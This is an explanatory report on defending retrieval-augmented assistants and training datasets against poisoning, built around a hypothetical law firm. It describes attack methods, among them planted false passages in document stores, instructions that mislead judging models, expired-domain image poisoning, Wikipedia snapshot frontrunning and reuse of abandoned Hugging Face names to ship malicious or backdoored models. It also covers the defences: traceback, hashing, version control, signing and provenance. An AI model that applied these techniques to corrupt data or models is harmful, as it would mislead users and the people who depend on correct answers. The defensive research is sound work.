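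The more resistant systems have drawbacks. The debating models gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without tampering. Korn acknowledges that the system that reads 2,600 passages may do well only because it sees so much correct text. The systems also rarely warned the user. With the crafted document in the store, the agent gave the correct answer and pointed out the contradiction in at most 14.9% of cases. The true figure is probably about half that, because the model that judged the answers over-counted such warnings.

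GPT-5-mini behaved very differently in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026). Across five attacks and two collections, it declined to answer 88% to 97% of the time and gave a planted answer only 3% to 10% of the time. The attacks and pipelines differed from Korn's, so the model alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a system is. Declining is safer than giving a wrong answer, but the lawyer still doesn't get an answer that a clean store could have supplied.

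### Medical and financial collections

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026) reports the largest drop in accuracy in a medical test, from 85.7% to 33.3%, when systems simply used false passages. The researchers had a model write false evidence for medical exam questions, such as an excerpt from an outdated guideline or a passage that reversed a warning about when not to use a drug. Three other models voted on each passage, and the researchers kept those that were subtle but wrong. They gave these passages directly to the model, so the experiment measures only how the passages affect answers once the model has them. A hospital's risk would also depend on how often its search returned such a passage.

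*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes the search step and reports smaller losses. On true-or-false questions about one X-ray collection, GPT-4o scored 67.4% without retrieval and 89.6% with a clean store. The stronger of two attacks reduced the score with retrieval to between 77.9% and 80.4%, depending on the search method. This was still higher than the score without retrieval, so a hospital that responded by switching retrieval off would have lost accuracy on that test. However, the average doesn't show which questions GPT-4o got wrong, and higher overall accuracy doesn't help a patient affected by one of those errors.

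*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tests defences on 57,638 financial documents, but it counts an attack as successful once the search returns a planted document. It does not measure how often a bank's assistant would then repeat the false claim.

### Filters, trusted sources and agreement

A simple filter rejects passages whose wording is unusually hard to predict (those with high perplexity). Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested such a filter against nine attacks on a collection of everyday search questions, and it missed every planted text. It caught more on a second collection, where some attacks left odd strings of words. The law firm's altered sentence is ordinary legal prose, so it contains no odd wording for this filter to detect.

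Filters for prompt injection have a different gap, because they are meant to catch planted instructions rather than false statements. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests such filters on fourteen kinds of text planted in commercial contracts. Nine are written to direct the review, and the filters should catch these. Three others make false assertions or claim authority, which the paper treats as a serious problem for contracts but outside the filters' scope. A note that wrongly calls a clause standard is one such false assertion.

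The firm could instead prefer trusted sources. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* compares open web search with search restricted to approved sources on neurology questions. This restriction excludes new pages published by strangers, but not an intruder's edits to an approved document. The firm would probably rank its own guidance first among trusted sources, and the altered note would keep that rank.

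Checking whether documents agree can help if the attacker controls only a minority of them. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, gets a separate answer from each retrieved passage and combines them. According to Zhang, Xin and colleagues, it fails once more than half of the retrieved passages are false. It also needs several accurate passages on the same point, which a firm with a single note on indemnities doesn't have.

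*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that treats agreement as a warning sign by raising an alarm when the same influential words recur across several retrieved passages, as they do when an attacker plants five copies of one claim. At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of clean searches. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets of clean passages chosen because they agreed strongly. One altered note would not trigger the alarm, because the words have to recur in several documents.

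Defenses against false text can also make a system ignore useful text. Zhang, Zeng and Xin found that Astute RAG, which weighs retrieved passages against what the model learned in training, handled false passages well but scored only 54.8% on research questions for which the passages were useful. Their own method keeps the model's answer without retrieval unless another approach looks reliably better. It averaged 78.9% over seven tests and scored 69.2% on its worst. The best-scoring alternative had nearly the same average but fell to 54.6% on its worst test. Relying on the model's training makes sense for medical exam questions, but it would work poorly for questions about a firm's private policy.

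### Comparing, reversing and logging versions

Version control suits reference documents better than training data because the text remains readable and separate after the system starts using it. If the firm stores every version of the guidance note, comparing the current text with the previous one shows the changed sentence, the account that changed it and the time of the change. A reviewer only has to check what has changed since the last approved version, rather than judge 120,000 passages for plausibility.

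Reversing the change is also quick. The firm restores the earlier text, splits it into passages again, runs the encoder on them and replaces the entries in the index. The system then retrieves the correct passage for the next question. If the firm restores the text but doesn't update the index, the system keeps using the false passage. By contrast, correcting a training example does not change a model that has already learned from it.

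*Cognis* (2026) describes a versioned memory store for AI agents. An update marks the old text as historical and creates a new entry with a higher version number and a link to the entry it replaces. An operator can follow the links to see what changed and when, or go back to an earlier state.

Ordinary searches should exclude superseded text unless the user asks for it. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a question about version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js. A standard system retrieved passages from three versions of the documentation, which disagreed about whether a function was experimental, stable or due for removal. A law firm that put every version of its guidance into one index could create the same confusion without any attacker, and might keep serving a false version after correcting it.

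Fixing the note doesn't correct the advice the assistant has already given. To correct that advice, the firm needs a log that links each answer to the exact document versions used. A document's title is not enough, because the altered and original notes have the same title. The system that Cui and Liu describe records the ranked search results with their identifiers, the passages sent to the model, the complete prompt and the answer. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reports on clinical systems also state the model's version, the date of use and the retrieval sources.

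If the intruder changed the note on 3 March and the firm noticed on 20 March, the log might show that the assistant gave 1,100 answers in that time, 60 of them with the altered passage in the prompt. The firm can run those 60 questions again with the earlier version of the note and everything else unchanged. Where the answer changes from "standard" to "needs review", a lawyer should look at the contract again. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the firm should run each version several times. The comparison takes minutes, whereas a similar test of a training example would mean training another model.

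A log cannot record every later use of an answer. If lawyers accepted some of the wrong verdicts and the firm later fine-tuned the assistant on them, the false guidance would pass from the reference store into the training data, and restoring the note would no longer remove it.

### Finding the passage behind a wrong answer

Often the firm will have a wrong answer but not know which document caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a program that traces the answer back to its source. It takes the question and the wrong answer from a user's complaint and retrieves the top passages again. A language model then checks whether each passage supports that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The program replaces the passages that do and repeats the check until it has a full set of passages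 that don't support the wrong answer.

In tests with three attacks on three collections, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the others. It is built for attacks that try to produce one chosen answer, and doesn't work when the attacker only wants to cause random errors.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues found a more serious weakness in RAGForensics when they tested attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on two collections, because instructions inside the texts misled the model that was judging them. Their own method, RAGOrigin, gives each passage one score based on how similar it is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how much it raises the probability of the wrong answer. It then divides the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. It wrongly flagged no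 more than 3% of sound passages and took about two seconds per case on a machine with eight powerful graphics chips. However, this division always produces a high-scoring group, even without an attack, so the firm needs separate grounds for believing that an attack took place.

For a long document, Cui and Liu's method RAGCharacter narrows the search further, to individual phrases. It hides one passage at a time in the logged prompt, reruns the model and checks whether the wrong answer disappears, then repeats this with sentences and phrases. The text it identified overlapped with the planted text, scoring 0.86 to 0.98 out of 1 on one collection and 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one. Older methods scored 0.14 or less on the first collection because they marked whole passages.

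The law firm might not need that precision for the guidance note. Once traceback has identified the passage, the firm can find the altered sentence by comparing the passage with its previous version, without rerunning the model. Hiding phrases one by one is more useful for a document that has no earlier version.

### Ordinary errors that resemble tampering

All of these methods identify text that supports a wrong answer, but somebody may have written that text in good faith. As a partial test, Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest removing the suspect passages and asking the question again. If the system gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it. The passages may still be honest mistakes even if the answer changes.

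An investigator could easily misjudge whether a legal research tool's wrong answer came from an altered document. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 on more than 200 legal questions. The tools from both companies gave false information, or cited sources that didn't support their claims, more than 17% of the time. Asked one test question, the LexisNexis tool cited real cases but stated that the "undue burden" test still governed abortion regulations in the United States, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. A planted note claiming that the old test still applied could have produced much the same answer.

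More likely, the search favours text that resembles the question, but a lawyer also needs to know whether a decision still stands and in which jurisdiction. The old and new cases can both be intact in the database.

More recent systems still make mistakes without any tampering. Korn's single-search system got 8% of its questions wrong, even though it always retrieved at least one correct passage. In the untampered tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, the error rate was between 6% and 20%. These tests used general-knowledge questions, and legal ones are probably harder.

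If the firm's assistant gives 2,000 answers a month, an error rate of 8% means 160 ordinary mistakes. The altered note might add 44 more, so nearly four in five wrong answers would still be ordinary mistakes. But the 44 would all concern uncapped indemnities, so they would stand out if the firm sorted complaints by subject. Unlike the ordinary mistakes, they would also share a recently changed passage, which the firm could identify by checking the prompts in the log and the version history.

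### Documents with no trusted earlier version

A live web page may change between the assistant's answer and the firm's investigation. The firm can keep a copy of the text the assistant retrieved, which proves what the model read, but it has no record of what the page contained earlier or who edited it. If the assistant searched a stored copy of the site instead, the firm would have a history, but the assistant would miss new court decisions until the next update.

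Vendor databases present a similar problem because a legal publisher might not let customers copy its whole collection or see its edits. Patil and colleagues face the same difficulty with commercial medical models whose exact versions are hidden from users. They suggest recording the dates of use and whatever version label the vendor provides, and keeping transcripts or a fixed sample of outputs where possible. Transcripts would at least show that the law firm got different answers to the same question in March and April, though not whether the publisher had changed a document, the search method or the model.

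Version control also does not flag a document that was already false when the firm first filed it. An outside author might supply a template contract whose drafting notes wrongly describe uncapped indemnities as standard. The firm saves it as version 1, and nobody edits it. If a lawyer later noticed a wrong answer, traceback could still identify the template, but the template's history would contain only one version.

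## How dataset version control works and which tampering it detects

Dataset version control lets a law firm find out whether its data has changed since a given moment, what changed, and which account changed it, but not whether the data was correct at that moment. It can therefore reveal tampering only if the firm took its first snapshot before the tampering and compares later copies with that snapshot.

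### Hashes for files and for whole datasets

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 digits and letters. If an intruder changes one label in a batch of 500 clauses from "needs review" to "standard", about half of the bits in the hash change. The calculation uses no secret, so the vendor, the firm and an outside auditor all get the same hash from the same file.

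An attacker could evade a hash check with a different file that has the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256, and trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Two older methods are weaker. Researchers have been able to construct pairs of files that share an MD5 hash since 2004 and a SHA-1 hash since 2017. Such pairs don't help an intruder replace a file that someone else wrote and hashed, because the intruder would have to match an existing hash. But a dishonest vendor could prepare both files in advance, show a reviewer the harmless one and later swap in the other. The vendor would need somewhere to hide a block of random-looking bytes, which is easier in an image or a compressed file than in a plain list of clauses.

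The vendor's data comes in 40 files, one per batch. The firm could keep 40 hashes, but it is easier to keep one. A program writes the name and hash of each file into a list and then hashes the list:

root = h(name₁, h(batch₁), …, name₄₀, h(batch₄₀))

If one label in batch 17 changes, the hash of that batch changes, which changes the list of hashes and the root hash computed from it. The firm can find the altered file by comparing the old list with the new one, since only entry 17 will differ. Data Version Control (DVC), a free tool that works alongside programmers' usual software, does this for folders. DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* gives the example of a folder with two images. The tool creates a small file listing each image's name and hash, and the hash of that file identifies the folder.

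Very large datasets need more than one list. lakeFS, a versioning system for data in cloud storage, sorts its records of files into ranges, hashes each range, and then hashes the list of ranges. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree. When one file out of a billion changes, lakeFS writes a new version of one range and a new list of ranges, and reuses everything else. In simulations on the file inventories of two companies, between 5% and 20% of the blocks changed each day. If those changes are spread evenly over 20 snapshots a day, at most 1% of the blocks change per snapshot, so each snapshot can reuse about 99% of the previous one.

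### Snapshots, authors and signatures

A snapshot, or commit, joins the root hash to some information about the change: who made it, when, why, and which snapshot came before. In Git, the version control system that most programmers use for code, the commit's identifier is a hash of all of this. Each identifier therefore depends on every earlier one. For the third version of a dataset:

ID₃ = h(root₃, author, time, message, ID₂)

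Altering version 1 changes ID₁, which changes ID₂ and ID₃. If a partner at the firm wrote ID₃ in a notebook in March, the firm can use that one string to check both the dataset and its recorded history.

The author's name and the time are weaker evidence than the hash. In Git, the author's own computer supplies both as text, and anyone can type a colleague's name. A digital signature makes the name harder to fake. Each employee signs with a private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. The NSA recommends signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who later revises it sign their revisions, using a signature method that quantum computers are not expected to break. A valid signature on a relabelled batch shows whose key approved it, but the key's owner may have been careless or dishonest, or someone may have stolen the key.

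### Comparing and reviewing changes

Suppose an associate wants to correct some labels in batch 17. In lakeFS or Git, the associate works on a branch, a separate line of versions that leaves the main data unchanged. A reviewer needs to read only the differences between the branch and the main version, and merges the branch if the corrections are sound. If somebody has relabelled 250 uncapped indemnities, the comparison will show 250 changed lines, and a lawyer who reads them will probably wonder why all the labels changed in the same way.

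A vendor's first delivery gets no such benefit, because all 20,000 clauses are new and there is no earlier version to narrow them down.

Tools differ in how precisely they show changes. Git compares text line by line, so if each clause is on its own line, the reviewer sees exactly which labels changed. lakeFS works with any file format but merges complete files, so the reviewer would learn only that batch 17 had changed and would need another program to find the affected clauses.

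When merging two branches, lakeFS compares them with the last version they had in common. If only one branch has changed a file since then, the merged version includes that change. If both have changed it in different ways, lakeFS reports a conflict and the merge fails. This stops colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but a poisoned batch that only the attacker's branch has changed merges without a conflict. A user can also tell lakeFS to settle all conflicts in favour of the incoming branch, in which case a bad change could replace a colleague's correction without anyone looking at either. The firm has to add its own rule that a second person must approve every merge into the training data.

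### How the tools differ

Git handles very large files poorly, so several tools keep only a small description of the data in Git and store the data elsewhere. GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* describes one such tool, Git LFS, which keeps a pointer file in the repository (the project's versioned folder) and the real file on another server. The pointer contains the file's size and its SHA-256 hash, the only hash type Git LFS supports. DVC also uses small description files, but it supports only MD5 for the files it tracks. For some data held outside its own storage, DVC records an identifier issued by the storage provider, so the user relies on the provider to change that identifier when the data changes.

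Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, gives each model or dataset its own Git repository. According to *Downloading files*, part of an older version of its documentation, small files have SHA-1 hashes and large ones have SHA-256 hashes.

Banks and other organisations with large tables often use formats that keep past versions of a table, such as Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg, so a user can retrieve the table as it was last Tuesday. These formats identify each version by a number rather than by a hash of its contents, so someone who can overwrite the underlying files may be able to alter an old version without changing its number. The formats are good for undoing mistakes, but a bank worried about tampering would need to add hashes.

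| Tool | Where the data is | What identifies a file's contents |
|---|---|---|
| DVC | Separate storage, with descriptions in Git | MD5 hash |
| Git LFS | Separate server, with pointers in Git | SHA-256 hash |
| lakeFS | The user's own cloud storage, at random addresses | Checksum kept with the commit's records |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face's servers | SHA-1 or SHA-256 hash |
| Delta Lake, Iceberg | The user's own storage | Usually nothing beyond the file's name and size |

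### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the law firm's training file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier, but not that the labels were correct at that time. The 250 false labels in the file could have got there in several ways, and whether a hash check detects them depends on who calculated the original hash and when.

| How the labels became false | When someone recorded the hash | Result before training |
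|---|---|---|
| A labeller at the vendor gave false labels from the start | Vendor, on finishing the batch | Match |
| An intruder changed the vendor's files a week before delivery | Vendor, before the intrusion | Mismatch |
| An intruder changed the vendor's files a week before delivery | Vendor, while packing the files for delivery | Match |
| Someone changed the firm's copy a week after delivery | Firm, on delivery | Mismatch |
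| An employee committed the change as a new version | Version control system, at the commit | Match |

The firm can detect the intrusion at the vendor only if the vendor hashed the batches before the intruder altered them and the firm receives the hashes by a route the intruder does not control. A list of hashes stored in the same folder as the data helps little, because whoever replaces the data can replace the list too. The vendor could instead sign the list or print the root hash in the contract.

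The firm is much better protected against tampering after delivery. An intruder who edits 250 labels in one batch changes one of the 40 file hashes, and one who spreads the edits over every batch changes all 40. Either way, the root hash no longer matches, and the firm can restore the copy it saved on delivery. Similarly, a matching hash for the downloaded base model shows that nobody has altered the weights since the developer published the hash, but it cannot reveal poison that entered the weights earlier through the pre-training text.

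A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack. If the vendor re-exports the same clauses with a different line-ending character, every hash changes even though the labels are the same. This is a minor nuisance for the law firm, because the vendor can explain the change, but it is a serious obstacle for datasets whose maintainers don't control the data.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

The $60 price that the NSA cites for poisoning an image collection comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). They studied ten image collections that maintainers distribute as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a person's name. They called the attack with lapsed domains split-view poisoning, because the user downloads pictures that the maintainer never saw. The attacker doesn't control the captions, because they are part of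 the list.

LAION-400M has 408 million images, and 0.71% of them were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The oldest collection, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, had 6.48% of its images on expired domains. New lists were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and by its release in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

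Carlini and colleagues then tested how much damage so few images could do. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. The trained model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In another experiment, they tried to make a safety filter mark a chosen picture as obscene and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

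An attack on an old list of image links matters only if people still download from it. To check, researchers bought six lapsed domains for each collection and logged the requests, returning error messages instead of images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two collections for signs of a real attack, looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

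The maintainer can stop this attack by hashing each image while compiling the list and publishing the hashes with the addresses. The user's software then discards any image that doesn't match its published hash. When the study began, only two face collections, PubFig and FaceScrub, had such hashes, and hardly anyone used them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one implemented the check.

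After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten collections, including LAION-400M and the three parts of the larger LAION-5B, published SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

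Hash checks also discard a lot of usable data. Conceptual Captions had 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original copies. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Most of the changes were probably innocent, since websites routinely resize images or save them in new formats. A perceptual hash, which COYO-700M uses, is designed to stay the same after such small changes, so it would keep more of these images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

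Distributing the images themselves would avoid the problem, but storage costs, privacy and copyright often rule this out. The NSA suggests that maintainers revisit the addresses from time to time and remove or review anything that has changed. That would keep the list reliable without discarding every resized photograph, if the maintainer has enough staff to review the changes.

### When the snapshot preserves the poison

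A hash cannot detect false text that was already in the data when the snapshot was taken. In an attack that Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning, someone edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot. The false text stays in the snapshot permanently, even after volunteers correct the live page, and everyone who downloads the snapshot gets an identical copy that passes the hash check.

Copying English Wikipedia takes nearly a day, so an attacker who knows the date of a snapshot also has to predict when the program will reach a given article. At the time of the study, the program copied articles in numerical order at a steady pace, and Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach an article to within about an hour on average. When volunteers reversed edits, they took longer than an hour about 32% of the time. After allowing for edits that would arrive too late and edits that volunteers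 would reverse in time, the researchers arrived at the 6.5% that the NSA cites.

The researchers did not test any of this on Wikipedia itself. Their estimate leaves out account bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, either of which would lower it considerably for an attack on the whole encyclopedia. It also assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker targeting a few articles, such as those on drug interactions, could try again at the next snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict, and models for those languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more.

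Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep the false text in place for the entire snapshot. If volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a single malicious edit is about:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

The other remedy is to hold the finished snapshot back for a day and apply any reversals that trusted moderators make in that time. On English Wikipedia, about 50% of reversals come within five minutes and 90% within a day. A day's delay would therefore cut the share of vandalism that survives from 50% to 10%. Both remedies work poorly for articles that few people watch, and neither affects a false statement that moderators read and accept.

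Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that it changed its procedure. The NSA was still recommending both remedies to collectors in 2025. The law firm could apply a similar delay to web pages that it copies into its document store, but it would then learn about new court decisions a day late.

### Names that can change their meaning

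Version control protects the firm only if the firm requests an exact version, and many programs specify only the dataset's name. According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, a download request that specifies no version gets the latest one on the main branch. If the firm runs the same training script in May and again in June, it may train on different data without knowing it.

Pinning means naming the exact version in the script. The examples in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* include a branch, a proposed change and a commit hash, which must be given in full rather than as the usual seven-character abbreviation. A branch moves whenever someone adds a commit to it, and the repository's owner can remove a tag such as "v1.0" and attach it to a different commit.

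Rule *B615* in Bandit, a security checker for Python code, flags any Hugging Face download that does not specify a commit hash, even if it names a branch or a tag.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old account name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's full name, and every program that downloaded the model by name would get the replacement.

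A deletion normally causes an error, which gives users some warning. Transferring a model to a new owner is more dangerous because users can end up with a stranger's model without seeing any interruption. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the former owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and the programs receive the stranger's model instead.

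Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial platforms that offered models from Hugging Face. On both, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed. They registered an abandoned name for each platform and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. Google has since begun scanning daily for orphaned models and blocking their deployment.

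The experiments used malicious code because it gives an immediate and visible result. An attacker could deliver a model with a backdoor in its weights the same way, and it would attract less attention. Pinning to a commit should block both, because the stranger's repository won't contain the old commit and the download will fail. The firm would then have no model, so Saraf and Balassiano also recommend checking anything important and keeping a private copy.

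### Insiders, administrators and checks that nobody runs

An employee with permission to commit can poison the data by following the normal procedure. The poisoned version has a valid hash and signature, and all later checks compare the data with that version. The history records the account, the time and the changed labels, which helps investigators and may deter some people, but it doesn't alert anyone to the poisoning. A second reviewer makes the attack harder unless the employee hides the false labels a few at a time among many legitimate corrections.

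An administrator can also change the history itself. In *Directly modify files on remote, bypassing DVC*, a thread on DVC's user forum, one user outlines a general tool that would overwrite files in storage, calculate new hashes and replace the old ones throughout the project's Git history. The user seems to have had an ordinary maintenance problem, but a dishonest administrator could follow the same plan. Afterwards all the hashes would match, and the history would contain no sign of the original labels.

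The rewriting can be detected from records kept outside the system. Each commit's identifier depends on the earlier ones, so changing an old commit changes its identifier and every later one. A colleague who still has last month's copy of the project, or the partner with ID₃ in a notebook, would notice the mismatch. If everybody downloads a fresh copy from the administrator's server each time, nobody has anything to compare it with.

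A more ordinary failure is that the software never recalculates the hash. DVC's *remote modify* describes a "verify" setting that makes the tool recalculate hashes when it downloads data. The setting may slow the download, and it is off by default for most kinds of storage. The exception is Google Drive, which DVC does not treat as trusted, according to DVC's *Google Drive*. With the setting off, someone who can write to the storage may be able to replace a file while leaving its old hash in place, and the user's download will finish without a warning.

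In the forum thread *How to identify data corruption?*, a DVC user describes an accidentally damaged file in Amazon's cloud storage that two of DVC's status commands failed to report. Adding the file again didn't repair it. The user noticed the damage only because a program that read the file stopped working. A list of clauses with 250 changed labels would have caused no such error, because the file would still be readable.

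Git-annex is another tool for managing large files with Git. Its *day 321 download verification* explains that the program had put off checking downloaded files until a separate maintenance check because hashing big files takes a lot of computation. Git itself always checks what it receives. Git-annex's developer decided that users would expect the same from git-annex and that skipping the check could weaken security, so the developer made checking the default, with a setting to turn it off.

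The NSA recommends checking the data store's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should abandon the run and audit the entire store. The law firm could do this with a few lines at the top of the training script that compare the root hash with the approved one and stop the run if the two differ. The firm should keep the approved hash where the people who edit the data cannot change it.

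### Public logs

The partner's notebook works because the administrator can't edit it. An append-only public log provides the same protection on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues propose one for datasets, modelled on certificate transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

Each time a maintainer releases a version, the log's operator adds an entry with the dataset's name, version and root hash. The operator builds a hash tree over all the entries and regularly publishes the tree's root. Outsiders keep copies of these roots. When a new one appears, they can ask for proof that the log still contains all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order. A user can also ask for proof that a particular entry is in the log. For a log with n entries, that proof needs only about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million entries, so checking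 it takes almost no time.

If an administrator rewrites version 1 of a dataset, its hash will no longer match the one in the public log. A vendor can't secretly send one law firm a different version, because the firm's copy wouldn't match the public entry. If a tag moves or a stranger takes over an abandoned account, the new hash appears as a new entry beside the old one, so users who check the log will see that the same name now refers to different data. The operator might still show different logs to different people, so outsiders have to compare the root hashes they receive to detect this.

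An organisation can keep a private log of changes to its data. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed, but accepts that organisations sometimes need to delete old material. If the log contains only hashes, a firm can delete a client's clauses and still keep evidence of which version it used. The firm can also publish a root hash without revealing the contracts behind it.

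Carlini and colleagues hope that public logs would also help people find and remove wrong captions. That could happen with an open image collection, where anyone can compare each picture with its caption. But the contract vendor's clauses are private, and an outsider reading the log would see only one hash for all 20,000 clauses, including the 250 with false labels.

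## What provenance records add and where they fail

Version control starts with the law firm's first snapshot, so it doesn't record how the vendor's 20,000 clauses were created. A provenance record covers that earlier period, but it is useful only if it is accurate and the firm can match it to the files it received.

### One record, field by field

Suppose the vendor sends a record with each batch of 500 clauses. The record for batch 17 might look like this:

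| Field | Entry | What the firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Contracts that companies filed with a stock-market regulator | Look up a sample of the filings |
| Collector and labeller | Vendor's own staff; labeller 23 | Very little without the vendor's help |
| Date | Collected in January, labelled 3–7 February | Whether the filings existed by January |
| Transformations | Removed duplicates and company names | Repeat the steps, if the vendor supplies the earlier file |
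| Licence | Commercial use allowed | Compare with the regulator's terms |
| Generating model | None | Almost nothing |

The source of a dataset is different from its supplier, which the firm knows because it paid for the data. *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), treats the supplier as easy to record automatically. It lists the original source among the harder fields because later users often can't obtain or verify it.

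The labeller is probably the most useful entry in a provenance record for dealing with label poisoning. A pseudonym such as "labeller 23" is enough to find everything that person labelled. If the vendor later discovers a break-in, the firm can use the date to pick out the batches that were on the vendor's server at the time.

Each transformation is an opportunity to change the data. Friedman and Leiserson note that the field still has no clear definition in 2026, and that a user may not know what happened to data before receiving it. A law firm will want to know the licence, though it doesn't show whether a label is right. If a chatbot wrote some of the clauses, the last field should give its name and version, and preferably the prompt.

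### How a signature ties the record to the files

Without further protection, anyone could attach this record to another batch or replace "labeller 23" with "labeller 9". The vendor prevents this by including the batch's hash in the record and signing the result:

record = (fields, h(batch 17), hashes of earlier records)

signature = Sign(vendor's private key, record)

A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. To verify it, the firm first checks the vendor's certificate, in which a company that confirms identities links the vendor's name to a public key. The firm uses that key to check the signature, then hashes the file it received and compares the result with the hash in the record. If the signature check fails, somebody has altered the record or the vendor never signed it. If the signature is valid but the hashes differ, the record is genuine but describes a different file.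 If both checks pass, the vendor (or someone with the vendor's key) made these statements about exactly these 500 clauses.

Links to earlier records matter because a single signature at delivery would not reveal that an intruder had changed labels a week before. Suppose the labelling team signs its finished file, and the packing team records the hash of the file it started from. If an intruder changes 250 labels in between, that hash will not match the signed file, and no recorded transformation will explain the difference. The firm can detect the mismatch only if the vendor passes on both records. The firm also has to repeat a transformation to confirm what it did, since a step described as "removed duplicates" could also have removed a few awkward clauses.

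### Formats and tools in 2026

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, designed a standard for signed records, called Content Credentials, for photos, videos and other media. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use the standard for datasets, software and models. A photo file can contain its own record, but most dataset formats cannot, so the record goes in a separate "sidecar" file. For a dataset split across many files, a top-level record lists each file's address and hash.

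The guidance treats a fine-tuned model as having two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The record for the law firm's assistant would therefore point to the records for the downloaded model and the 24,000 clauses. The guidance treats small adapters the same way. It also suggests a separate record for each intermediate state of a model, so that users can trace later releases back to a shared ancestor. It does not yet cover several models working together.

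C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of its provenance standard in January. It reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications, but that figure covers every use of the standard, so it is a poor measure of how many training datasets have provenance records.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a simpler tool for signing model files and letting users verify them. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) say in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it works with models of any format and size. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF specification to sign every model it publishes in its catalogue. OpenSSF also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them.

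Automatic signing removes the main excuse for not signing, but weights that an intruder replaced before the upload get signed too. The tool also accepts certificates that signers issue to themselves. With these, a user can confirm that the same key signed two releases but needs another way to learn whose key it is.

An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, including its models, datasets and software. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published recommended fields for one. Ten of the fields describe each dataset. They include its hash, its licence and its provenance, which covers sources, collection, processing, labelling and, for model-written data, the method used to create it. The recommended fields cover the hash algorithm for models but not for datasets, so a recipient may have to guess how to recompute a dataset's hash.

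Whoever compiles the bill of materials should sign it, but this need not be the company that made the system. If a consultant compiles it from public documents, the consultant signs it, and its entries are only as reliable as those documents.

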